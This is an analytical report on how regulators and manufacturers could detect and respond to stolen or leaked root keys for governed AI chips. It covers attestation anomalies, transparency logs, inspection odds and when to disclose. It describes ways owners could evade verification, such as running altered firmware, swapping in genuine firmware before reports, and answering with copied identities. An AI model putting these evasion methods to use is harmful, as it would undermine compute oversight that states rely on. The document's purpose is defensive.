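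If both keys are lost, the owner can run altered firmware on a real chip and answer the verifier as a chip that doesn't exist. The report looks the same as when only the identity root key is lost, but the owner now has a real chip running without restrictions.

| Key lost | What the verifier sees | What could still expose the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware root key | A genuine chip with an unknown firmware hash | The hash, if the chip reports |
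| Identity root key | An apparently perfect chip | Factory records, or an inspection that finds no chip |
| Both | An apparently perfect chip | Factory records, power use or inspection |

Factory records can be decisive in the last two cases. If the factory recorded every chip's public identity key, the verifier can reject any key that isn't in those records, even if its certificate is valid. The thief would then need the private key of a real chip or a way to add an entry to the records.

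All of this assumes that no one can extract the secrets stored in real chips and the processors they work with. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* describes 2025 work in which researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology showed that false attestations could pass as fully valid. Intel and AMD replied that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat models. That is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's staff, but the owner of a governed chip always has physical access to it.

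### Firmware that matches no reference value

An unknown hash from a genuine chip is the most direct sign of a stolen firmware root key. Changing a single bit in any stage the chip measures changes the hash, so the verifier can detect the change without knowing what the altered firmware does.

A mismatch can also have causes other than theft. The manufacturer may have given one customer a test build, or someone may have physically disturbed the chip so that its signature check did not work. The pattern of mismatches helps to distinguish these explanations. Random errors would rarely produce the same wrong hash twice, so one unknown hash on 200 chips suggests that somebody built a firmware version and distributed it. The manufacturer can check whether its own staff did so. If investigators also obtain the file and find a valid signature on it, they know that someone signed firmware outside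 the normal process.

The main weakness is timing. A report describes the firmware the chip started with, so an owner who knows when the next report is due can restart the chip with genuine firmware, send the report and switch back. Unannounced challenges make this harder, because a chip running altered firmware has no time to restart if the verifier requires an answer within seconds. The measurement also covers the firmware only as it was when it loaded. The DICE draft has a flag for software that the device does not measure again after loading, and an attacker could change that software while it runs.

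Caliptra provides an additional signal when a thief attacks someone else's chips. Both the manufacturer and the owner must sign the firmware, and the chip's certificate includes a hash of the owner's public key. If the chip's fuses also hold that hash, a thief with only the manufacturer's key cannot start altered firmware. Otherwise, the thief can substitute a different owner key, but the certificate will then contain a different hash. This does not stop an owner from removing a licence check, because the owner can supply the second signature.

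### A signed image missing from the records

A manufacturer that keeps a complete list of everything it has signed can check any suspicious file against it. A transparency log makes the list public, so outsiders can check too.

Google runs such a log for its Pixel phones. According to its page *Pixel Binary Transparency*, Google adds an entry for each factory image for the Pixel 6 and later models, with the build's name and a digest of the data that the phone uses to verify its software. The page describes the case of an attacker who signs a malicious image with Google's own key. Anyone who receives the image can look it up and find no entry. Publishing to the log is separate from signing, so stealing the key does not let the thief add an entry. By May 2026 Google had launched two logs, one for Pixel firmware and one for its Android system apps.

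Sigsum, a free logging system, does the same for any kind of signed file. Möller, of the Swedish company Glasklar Teknik, describes its log as a tree of hashes. The log hashes its entries, then combines the hashes in pairs, level by level, until a single root hash remains. Changing an old entry would change the root, so anyone who kept an earlier root can detect tampering. To prove that a file is in a log of a million entries, the operator supplies about 20 hashes, enough to recompute the root. A chip manufacturer signs so few releases that anyone could read its whole log.

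Möller notes that Sigsum can't stop an attacker from using a stolen key but aims to detect such attacks, which may deter some attackers. Detection requires someone to have the forged file and look it up in the log. Secure boot doesn't require proof that firmware was logged, as browsers can for website certificates. A state that runs altered firmware only in its own data centres would therefore never need to show the file to anyone.

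Glasklar Teknik's *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* suggests a way to require logging for systems such as Intel Boot Guard, which can check signatures but not logs. The private key would sit in a hardware security module that signs a file only after verifying proof that the file is already in the log. An intruder or dishonest employee who used the module would therefore leave a public entry. But because the module enforces this rule, a thief who copied the key out of it could sign without logging anything.

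A log would also help against a dishonest manufacturer. If verifiers accepted only firmware whose hash is in the log, the manufacturer could not approve a special version for one customer, even on a government's orders, without the approval becoming visible. Ordinary reference values don't give this protection, because the manufacturer controls them.

### Chips the factory never made, and chips in two places

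For years, manufacturers installed private attestation keys in Android phones at the factory, and some of these keys leaked. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that people can load a leaked key onto other devices, whose attestations then look valid until Google revokes the key.

Google responded with a scheme in which the factory no longer installs a private key in each phone. The factory instead extracts a public key from the phone, which later receives short-lived certificates over the internet (Android Developers Blog, 2022). A thief who breaks into the factory's records then finds only public keys, which are useless for forging reports. Google made the scheme optional in Android 12 and compulsory in a later release.

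The same records would let a verifier of AI chips spot an invented chip. An invented chip with a new serial number would be missing from the records, and one with a real chip's serial number would have the wrong public key. The check depends on complete and accurate records. If the factory forgot to register some chips, their honest owners would trigger false alarms. CHIPS Alliance also warns that someone on the production line could replace a chip's certificate request with their own, which would enter a false identity into the records as genuine.

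A key copied from a real chip passes the factory check because it is on the list, but the verifier might still notice two devices using the same key. Suppose the verifier sends challenges at the same moment from two servers 4,000 kilometres apart, and both get correct answers within 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and each signal makes a round trip, so each answer came from within 1,500 kilometres of its server. No single device can be that close to both. However, the owner of a copied key can avoid detection by this method by keeping the real chip offline while the copy answers for it.

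In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising a GPU by small physical differences between chips instead of by a key. Their method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests. Such a fingerprint could help if both root keys were lost, because neither key would let a thief forge it. It is less clear whether the method would work across a million ageing chips, or against an owner whose altered firmware interferes with the measurement.

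### Counters and licences that do not fit

The DICE draft lets a chip report the security version number of its firmware. If the manufacturer's latest release is version 12 and a chip reports version 13, someone may have signed firmware without the manufacturer's knowledge. A sudden jump to the highest possible number would suggest sabotage, because it would lock out later genuine releases. According to the CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra reserves 128 bits of fuses for this number and one more bit that turns off the version check. A verifier would want to know if that last bit had changed.

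These signs are mainly useful for detecting careless thieves. A careful thief would give altered firmware the same version number as the current release and leave the counter unchanged. An altered boot stage can also misreport any counter unless an earlier, genuine stage reports it instead.

 

The regulator can compare licence records with the chip's activity. Petrie's sample licence lasts just under a week at full speed, so a chip that ran without a break for ten weeks would need about ten licences. If the regulator issued only four and the chip reports constant use, the owner may have forged the others or removed the check. A licence number that the regulator never issued is stronger evidence, because it points directly to the licence key. Both signs disappear if the owner keeps buying licences that the chip no longer needs, which may be a cheap way to avoid attention.

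### Power use and location

Measurements taken outside the chip don't depend on its firmware. Baker and colleagues propose attaching power meters and other sensors to data centres, and tapping the network connections between chips. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them at full load use about 7 megawatts, before cooling. An owner who says 10,000 chips are idle for lack of licences would struggle to explain that much extra demand.

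Power meters can show that chips are working, but not whether a licence covers the work. They also miss undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues expect that owners could get around these sensors until researchers solve several problems, such as predicting how much power a given AI workload should use.

Location checks that time a chip's signed reply are closer to deployment. Relaying the signal to a distant chip only adds delay, so it can't make the chip seem nearer, but a forged chip identity replying from near the server would still pass. CSET favours combining this method with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It expects the method to produce leads but warns of significant shortcomings.

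Nvidia already has a broadly similar system. Its Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). In November 2026 the company said it would make the tool compulsory for non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPUs. But 100,000 is only about a fortieth of the data-centre GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2023.

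### Chips that fall silent

An owner who can't forge a good report can send none, so a missing report can expose cases that the other attestation signals don't. This fails if the owner has a copied or forged identity, because another device can then answer in the missing chip's place. A report may also be missing because the chip broke, lost its network connection or reached the end of its working life.

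Suppose that 5% of a million chips fail or retire each year, so 50,000 stop reporting, or about 137 a day. An owner who diverted 10,000 chips evenly over the year would add 27 a day, which might look like a bad batch of hardware. Diverting them all in one week would add more than 1,400 a day, and the regulator would probably notice. The regulator could make diverted chips easier to distinguish from dead ones by requiring owners to return dead chips or prove their destruction. Chips that smugglers diverted before their first report would need a different check, such as comparing sales records with the list of chips that have ever reported.

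### Irregularities in the key's custody records

The other signals appear only after a thief has used the key, but custody records might reveal the theft earlier. These records show who entered the room where the key is kept, where the backups are, and how many times the hardware security module has signed. If a manufacturer has issued 12 releases with three signed files each, the module's counter should read 36, and a reading of 37 would need an explanation.

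The module's counter reveals unauthorized use of the module, but not signing done elsewhere with a copied key. Missing backups or an unexplained export would be better evidence of copying. Clean records are only modest reassurance, because an intruder may have altered them, and recovering the key mathematically would leave no trace in them.

Outside audits make the records more credible. Under one option in Google's phone scheme, a manufacturer can run its own certificate authority, but the Android Open Source Project says that it must first pass an audit of its factory's physical security, its signing equipment and its incident response plans. In a 2022 talk on Sigsum at OSFC, a conference on open-source firmware, the speaker said that misuse of a company's signing key is difficult to detect unless the company makes its use of the key transparent.

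### False alarms

A chip that hasn't been tampered with can still fail attestation for ordinary reasons. Nvidia issued an advisory about one such case on its Hopper GPUs. When part of a GPU's memory goes bad, Nvidia's diagnostics can permanently switch off the faulty channel by programming fuses. The repair changes the measurements the chip reports. Drivers before version r550.127.05 did not account for this change, so repaired chips failed attestation with a measurement mismatch, just as a chip with altered firmware would.

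Nvidia told customers to update their drivers and to show the advisory to their security teams if they had seen failures. The advisory was necessary, but it gives a dishonest owner a plausible excuse for failures. A verifier can test the excuse by updating the driver, after which a repaired chip should pass. The verifier can also check which of the chip's 64 measurements are wrong, because a memory repair shouldn't change the hash of the firmware.

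Even rare errors add up in a large fleet. If one million chips report daily and one report in 100,000 contains a false anomaly, the verifier gets:

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 false alarms a day

That is 3,650 a year. A small team could investigate them all, but after a few hundred harmless cases it might start to dismiss them. The State Department's analysts caught Storm-0558 partly because they followed up an alert that had raised false alarms before.

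Requesting a second report from the chip would remove most random errors, since the chance of two in a row is one in ten billion if they are independent. It wouldn't help with memory repairs, which produce the same mismatch every time. Counting alarms over a longer period could also reveal altered chips. If they added three alarms a day to the usual ten, nobody could tell on a single day, because the daily count already varies randomly by about three. Over 30 days, the verifier would expect 300 alarms, give or take 17, and would get 390. This assumes a steady rate of false alarms, which a single faulty driver release could change.

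### Physical inspection

An inspector can check a chip without relying on its report, for example by reading the firmware from its storage with separate equipment. If a fraction f of chips are altered and the inspector checks n at random, the probability of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If 1% of chips are altered, an inspector who checks 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, almost regardless of the fleet's size. In a fleet of a million, 1% is 10,000 chips, which is the scale of unauthorised use that Petrie wants to prevent. If only 0.1% are altered, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance of finding one.

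The formula assumes that the inspector always recognises an altered chip. If the owner has enough warning to restore the genuine firmware on half of the altered chips, the probability of detection with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%. The choice of chips must also be random across the whole fleet. Suppose the fleet is spread equally over 100 data centres, and every altered chip is in one of them. An inspector who checks 30 chips at each of ten sites has made 300 checks, but has only a 10% chance of visiting the right site.

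Inspection cannot find altered chips that inspectors cannot reach. Smuggled chips, which are the most likely to have altered firmware, are also the least likely to be on an inspector's list. The f in the formula is the altered share of the chips available for inspection, not of all chips. If 90% of the altered chips are in a country that refuses inspectors, f falls to about 0.1%, and 300 checks have only a 26% chance of finding one. If all of them are there, f is zero and no number of checks will find one.

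### What the signals are worth under theft and leakage

After a silent theft, a signal is valuable if it can reveal that the key is lost. After a leak, the loss is already public, and the regulator needs to find out which chips are affected. The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how many altered chips set one off. With ten false alarms, that chance is 9% if one altered chip sets off an alarm, and 98% if a leak leads to 500 doing so.

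| Signal | Silent theft | Public leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown firmware hash | Could reveal the theft, if an altered chip reports | Identifies altered chips that still report |
| Signed image missing from the log | Strong evidence, if someone finds the image | Adds little, since anyone can sign |
| Unregistered or duplicate identity | Could reveal the loss of the identity root key | Separates real chips from invented ones |
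| Odd counters or licence use | A weak lead that a careful thief can avoid | Points to owners who have stopped renewing |
| Power or location that contradicts the report | Power use helps even if both keys are lost | The same, with more sites to check |
| Silence | Ambiguous, especially if gradual | Strong if many chips stop reporting just after the leak |
| Custody irregularities | May reveal the theft before the key is used | Help to establish what else the thief took |

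A leak gives investigators one advantage. People who unlock their chips will probably download a few popular altered firmware images instead of writing their own. Investigators can download the same images, calculate their hashes and search past and future attestation reports for those hashes.

The hardest theft to detect is by a state that uses the stolen firmware root key only on smuggled chips in its own closed data centres. Those chips never report, no outsider sees the altered image, and inspectors can't enter. Custody records might still reveal the theft. If they don't, the regulator would depend on sources largely unrelated to the chips' security features. Baker and colleagues list whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, supplemented by satellite images.

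## How the response differs

After a public leak, the regulator knows that the key is lost and has to limit the damage quickly. After a suspected silent theft, it doesn't know whether there is any damage, and a careless first move could warn the thief. No government or manufacturer seems to have published a plan for losing an AI chip root key, so the right sequence of actions in each case has to be inferred from how the keys work and what owners of comparable keys have done.

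### After a public leak

The regulator and the manufacturer would need to take six steps, starting with the quickest:

1. Confirm that the key is real by computing its public half and comparing it with the one in the chip.
2. Stop relying on the key at the verifier.
3. Tell everyone, including chip owners, cloud customers and other governments.
4. Stop shipping chips that trust the key.
5. Switch chips already sold to a spare key, if they have one.
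6. Set a deadline for the switch, and treat the chips of owners who miss it as ungoverned.

The first step takes minutes, but skipping it would let anyone disrupt the chip trade by posting a random number and calling it Nvidia's key. The second and third can follow within hours. Telling everyone does little harm because attackers can already download the key. It also warns honest owners, who can then restrict who sends firmware to their machines.

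Stopping shipments costs more. If the chips in the warehouse have a spare key, the factory can switch them to it before sale. If they don't, the manufacturer, like Keystone, has genuine products it can no longer vouch for. Keystone decided to destroy 18,835 devices. The same number of H100s, at $30,000 each, would be worth about $565 million, so a chip manufacturer would probably look for an alternative, such as selling them only to buyers who accept regular inspections.

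Treating a chip as ungoverned means assuming that it can run anything and counting it as computing power outside the rules. This is harsh on an owner who is just slow, but the regulator can't easily tell a slow owner from one who has removed the licence check. Baker and colleagues note that refusing to cooperate with verification could count as a sign of a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation. The deadline matters even if nearly everyone meets it, because a 99% response in a fleet of a million chips still leaves 10,000 unswitched.

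### Why revocation in the chip needs the owner

A verifier revokes a key by changing a list on its own computers. A chip's list of trusted keys is in its fuses, and only the chip itself can change them, while it is switched on and running suitable firmware. That firmware arrives through a host computer that the owner controls. On a chip with a spare key, a careful switch would go like this:

1. The manufacturer signs a new firmware release with the spare key.
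2. The owner installs it, and the chip checks it against the public half of the spare key.
3. Once the new firmware is running, it writes a fuse that revokes the old key.
4. The chip restarts and attests that it now rejects the old key.

The old key should be revoked only after the new firmware works, because revoking it earlier could leave the chip with no firmware it can start. The design also has to stop firmware signed with the old key from revoking the spare key. Otherwise, a thief could use the stolen key to lock the manufacturer out.

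An owner can prevent all this by not installing the release. The regulator can't reliably switch the chips off remotely either, because, as Petrie points out, an "off" signal may not reach chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown places. Petrie's designs therefore make a chip stop by default when its licences run out, but this fails if the owner has the firmware root key or the licence key. Even without either key, owners may have saved up licences that would keep their chips running after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that, before granting more licences, regulators ask for attestations that the owner has used the old ones.

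After the spare key's first release is sent out, chips must also stop accepting the stolen key. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, observes that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable trust anchors remain. An attacker can deceive a chip that accepts both keys as easily as one that accepts only the stolen key.

| Key lost | What the verifier can do alone | What needs the owner |
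|---|---|---|
| Firmware root key | Accept only firmware hashes on a list that the thief could not have changed | Installing firmware signed with the spare key and revoking the old key |
| Identity root key | Drop the old root certificate and check each chip against the factory's records | Installing any new certificates that belong on the chip |
| Licence key | Stop treating a valid licence as proof of permission | Installing firmware with the regulator's new public key (not possible in the off-switch design) |

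*What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) gives a recent example of the same divide. In early December 2026, security specialists began to suspect that P-256, a common type of elliptic-curve key, had become weak. Chrome gave certificate authorities little more than a week to stop using P-256 for keys that sign other certificates. Trusted platform modules (TPMs), the security chips that hold many computers' private keys, are much harder to change. Most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and RSA-2048, an older type of key that signs much more slowly.

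### After a suspected silent theft

The first task is to test the suspicion through channels the thief can't see. An intruder who took the key may still be reading the manufacturer's email, including the investigators' messages. The investigators should meet in person, use computers that have never been on the company's network, and examine copies of the logs away from the live system.

Evidence from outside the company is safer still. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, and a stolen root key directly undermines only the chips' own security features. Power meters and national intelligence suit a secret investigation better than staff interviews, because interviewing dozens of engineers would soon alert the whole company to a problem.

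Next, the investigators need the earliest date on which the thief could have had the key, which may be well before the first suspicious event. Suppose that an auditor sealed the signing equipment on 1 March, the surviving logs begin on 1 June, and an intruder first appears in them on 10 June. The investigators should use 1 March, the last date on which anyone could show that the key was safe. They may be tempted to use a later date, as Keystone did when it chose the day it found its intruder.

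The regulator should then stop relying on attestations made since that date, at least until other evidence supports them. How much it can still trust them depends on which key was compromised. Reports from chips built to the DICE standard keep most of their value if only the firmware root key is compromised, but much less if the identity root key may be compromised too. The regulator would also have to revisit decisions it based on the doubtful reports, such as export licences for the owner's next order.

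At this stage, only the people who control the key, the regulator's investigators and whoever will prepare the replacement should know. Adding many more people would be unsafe. If each person has a 1% chance a month of letting the news slip (an illustrative figure), the chance of a leak in the first month is about 10% for a group of ten, 40% for 50 and 87% for 200. Such a leak would not expose the key, but the thief might hear the news.

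Meanwhile, the manufacturer can prepare the replacement key. It should create the key on new equipment in a different place, since an intruder who got into the old signing system may still have access. A company that already changes its keys on a published schedule can bring the next change forward slightly without attracting much attention.

The regulator then inspects selected sites. If a regulator that normally visits 20 data centres a month suddenly visited every site in one country, the thief would understand why. The regulator could instead keep the total at 20 and choose some of the sites based on its suspicion. Fewer of the visits would be random, but the search would be harder to notice.

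The last step is to decide when to tell everyone else, and the regulator may have good reasons to wait.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to tell

A state that learned of the theft from a spy or an intercepted message could expose its source by announcing it. Delaying the announcement also lets investigators learn how far the thief has gone, because a thief who feels safe keeps using the key, and each use may reveal another site or batch of chips. Finally, the delay gives the manufacturer time to prepare the replacement, so owners can install it when they hear the news.

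In the meantime, treaty partners and cloud customers keep relying on false assurances. The key may also spread, because the thief could sell it or lose it to another intruder.

Announcing a theft does not normally give anyone else the key, but it may change what the thief does. A manufacturer that knows about the theft will try to replace the key, so the thief has less reason to save it for a crisis and may use it immediately or publish it. This is the best argument for having the replacement ready before announcing the theft.

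### A rule for when to stop waiting

Suppose the regulator reconsiders the question each month. Waiting another month pays only if

b > g + pL

where:

- **b** is the expected benefit of waiting the extra month.
- **g** is the thief's extra gain during that month, measured by the damage to others that an announcement would have prevented.
- **p** is the chance that the key spreads more widely during the month.
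- **L** is the added loss if it spreads while nobody else has had a warning.

g includes only damage that an announcement would stop. Running altered firmware in a closed data centre therefore adds little to g, while deceiving a verifier adds much more.

This example uses invented numbers, with amounts in millions of dollars. An announcement has a 25% chance of provoking the thief into publishing the key. Publication would cost 400 with no replacement ready, 200 after one month of preparation, 100 after two and 80 after three. The first month of preparation is therefore worth 25% × (400 − 200) = 50. Investigating in secret is worth another 20 in the first month, 10 in the second, 5 in the third and nothing after that. Each month, g is 15 and there is a 5% chance that the key spreads, which would add a loss of 300.

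| Month of waiting | Benefit, b | Cost, g + pL | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 + 20 = 70 | 15 + 15 = 30 | Wait |
| Second | 25 + 10 = 35 | 15 + 15 = 30 | Wait |
| Third | 5 + 5 = 10 | 15 + 15 = 30 | Disclose |

The regulator should wait two months before announcing the theft. If the thief were doing more than 55 of preventable damage a month, the regulator should announce the theft at once.

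If the chip has no spare key, the rule favours an immediate announcement, even though the regulator has no repair to offer. Most of the benefit of waiting came from preparing the repair. Without that preparation, b is 20 in the first month, which is less than the cost of 30. Staying silent for good would avoid the 25% chance of a loss of 400, an expected loss of 100, but by the end of the fifth month silence would have cost more than that, even after subtracting the benefits of the investigation.

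After a public leak, the case for waiting disappears. There is no secret source to protect, and the manufacturer can prepare the replacement just as fast in the open, so b is close to zero. The key has already spread, which removes pL from the sum, but g now includes the gains of everyone who downloads it. Any positive g is enough to rule out waiting.

The rule's weakness is that the people best placed to estimate b often benefit from silence. A manufacturer postpones repair costs and lawsuits for as long as nobody knows. At each monthly review, it could sincerely believe that another month of silence would help. A deadline fixed at the start, before anyone knows how embarrassing the findings will be, would limit this bias.

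### NIST's guidance and the US disclosure process

In Barker's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to revoke a compromised key and stop using it to protect anything new. Keyfactor's *NIST Standards for Private Key Management* lists "suspended" as a separate key state from "compromised". An owner who only suspects a theft can suspend the key during the investigation, then restore or revoke it.

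For a public leak, this advice agrees with the waiting rule. For a suspected theft, suspension is sensible in principle but works poorly on chips, because a chip doesn't check whether the firmware root key has been suspended before it accepts a signature. Suspending the key stops the manufacturer from signing, but not the thief. It would also delay ordinary security fixes, and the sudden halt in firmware releases might alert the thief anyway.

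Intelligence agencies follow a different procedure, the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which is meant to decide whether the government tells the public about security flaws it finds or keeps them secret. Privacy researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the process favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. It may not cover a stolen signing key either, since the key is not a flaw in a product.

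Soghoian recalls Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used encryption library that let attackers read keys and passwords from a server's memory. When the bug became public in April 2014, Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known about it for at least two years and had used it. The NSA denied this.

When applying the waiting rule, a regulator treats g, the thief's gain, as a reason not to wait. An agency that is exploiting a secret flaw is in the thief's position, so it treats g as a reason to wait. If a regulator's own government had stolen a key, or had learned how to use someone else's copy, the regulator and its government would disagree about disclosure even if they agreed on every fact.

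### Keys recovered by mathematics

An owner can also lose control of a key without anyone copying it, as eMudhra did. Its keys were easy to calculate because they were badly made, but a mathematical discovery could make well-made keys easy to calculate too. Every chip contains the public half of the root key, so an attacker already has the number from which to calculate the private half.

On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026) cited recent discoveries by AI companies when it urged operators of sensitive US government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) issued a joint statement with OpenAI, another leading AI company. Each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies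 said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

The companies' response resembles the sequence for a silent theft. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. They then announced the problem but withheld the methods.

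An announcement usually doesn't reveal the key, but announcing a mathematical weakness can, so it makes sense to withhold the methods. Anyone who reads a complete method and has enough computing power can recover every key of the affected type. In eMudhra's case, people recovered the keys within hours of the public announcement. The browser makers had blocked those keys in the preceding three days, a short wait that the rule supports.

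The rule also explains why Anthropic had been more open in the summer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. The attacks affected no system in use, so L was close to zero and there was little reason to wait.

By December, L was very large, but p was probably also high, because two companies had found weaknesses separately and acknowledged in their statement that American labs are not the only ones doing research. That favours an early warning. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the companies gave one, because they also withheld the dates of the discoveries.

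The NSA announced a problem while concealing its details, but this didn't work for long. On the day of the advisory, Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, compared the algorithms flagged in it with those left out and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Anyone else could have done the same. A regulator that told owners to replace one particular kind of key would give away a similar hint, even if it withheld the details.

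AI chips are more exposed to such a discovery than browsers. The NSA warned that the algorithms behind firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust "may be difficult or impossible to update after acquisition", and told operators to plan for replacing hardware where necessary. The danger varies by chip. The NSA's advisory still accepts RSA keys of about the size that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use to check firmware, though only as a stopgap, which suggests that the weakness doesn't affect those keys. But Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA was affected too (post reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

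Petrie's off-switch circuits would be at greater risk. The main design checks licences with an elliptic-curve signature, using a public key permanently wired into each circuit. Petrie anticipates the problem and suggests mixing several kinds of circuit on one chip, some using other algorithms and some using no cryptography. An attacker has to get past most of the circuits, so breaking one algorithm would be enough only if most of them used it. But some of the alternatives need secret values that the regulator also stores, and a thief could steal those in bulk, as GCHQ did with SIM card keys.

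A mathematical attack that breaks the main key would also break a spare key of the same type, so the spare should use a different algorithm. Storing only a hash of the spare's public key in the chip also helps, because an attacker then has no public key to work from until the manufacturer first uses the spare.

The cost of the attack also matters. Garrett estimates that extracting a private key from a TPM costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a weak key inside a TPM may still be safer than a strong one on a disk. This doesn't hold for a root key, because an attack costing $10 million would be pointless against one device but would cost only $10 per chip against a key that controls a million chips. If such attacks are possible but expensive, root keys are likely to be among the first targets.

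### The cost of a false alarm

The December warnings were about real weaknesses, but they show how much harm an unclear alarm can do. The NSA described the discoveries as part of a "significant threat", but a statement it issued with two other agencies the same day found no "immediate and widespread threat". Constantin reported in *Prince* (2026) that Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, fell to a two-year low. On 3 December, experts cited in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the companies confirmed the weaknesses two days later, after a week of conflicting warnings that had unsettled markets.

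Soghoian's main worry was that panic would lead to a rushed upgrade. Rushing costs more and can take important systems out of service. Engineers fixing the Y2K bug, by contrast, had years before 2000 to plan and test their repairs.

A suspected key theft may also be a false alarm. Suppose an action costs c if no theft happened and saves s if one did. The action is worth taking when the probability of theft exceeds c / (c + s). With invented figures, if preparing a replacement key would waste $50 million in a false alarm and save $400 million in a real theft, the threshold is 11%. If shutting down working chips would waste $2 billion in a false alarm and save the same $400 million in a real theft, the threshold is 83%. The regulator can therefore take the cheap steps on slight suspicion and wait for strong evidence before taking the expensive ones.

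Revoking a key in the chip needs particularly strong evidence because a blown fuse cannot be reset. A chip with two spare keys can survive only two revocations. A hostile state that could provoke false alarms might use up the spares without stealing anything, for example by planting signs of an intruder on the signing network.

### When several states share the regime

If several states rely on the same chips, one of them may be the thief. Telling every partner about the suspected theft would then alert the thief, but telling only some would leave the rest relying on false assurances, and they would resent it when they found out.

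The events of December give a mild preview. The US government and some large American companies had advance knowledge, and British officials publicly confirmed the discovery within a day of the NSA's advisory. Most other users had to rely on press reports and inferences like Valsorda's, and Soghoian understood that those who knew more had promised to keep quiet. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, speculated that the agency had known of the weakness for years and agreed to disclosure only because AI models could now find it. There is no public proof of this, but partners in a chip regime would have similar suspicions about whichever government heard first.

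A rule that requires every state to agree before disclosure gives the thief a veto, but if any single state can decide, a state that wants to escape the agreement could announce a theft that never happened. Suppose five states share the regime and up to two might act together in bad faith. Requiring three votes for a decision prevents those two from blocking it, as they could if it needed four votes, or forcing it, as they could if it needed only two.

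Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, to guard against abuse. Joint approval suits decisions such as revoking a key in every chip or refusing all new licences. A private warning to the other states is easier to withdraw, so the case for letting one state issue it alone is stronger.

The states could also agree on the waiting period in advance. For example, a state that suspects a theft might have 60 days to investigate in secret before it had to tell all the others. The thief would gain at most 60 days from its partners' caution, and no state would have to justify its silence case by case. Such a deadline is hard to enforce, since only the investigating state knows when its suspicion began, but agreeing on it beforehand would still be easier than during a dispute over who had stolen the key.
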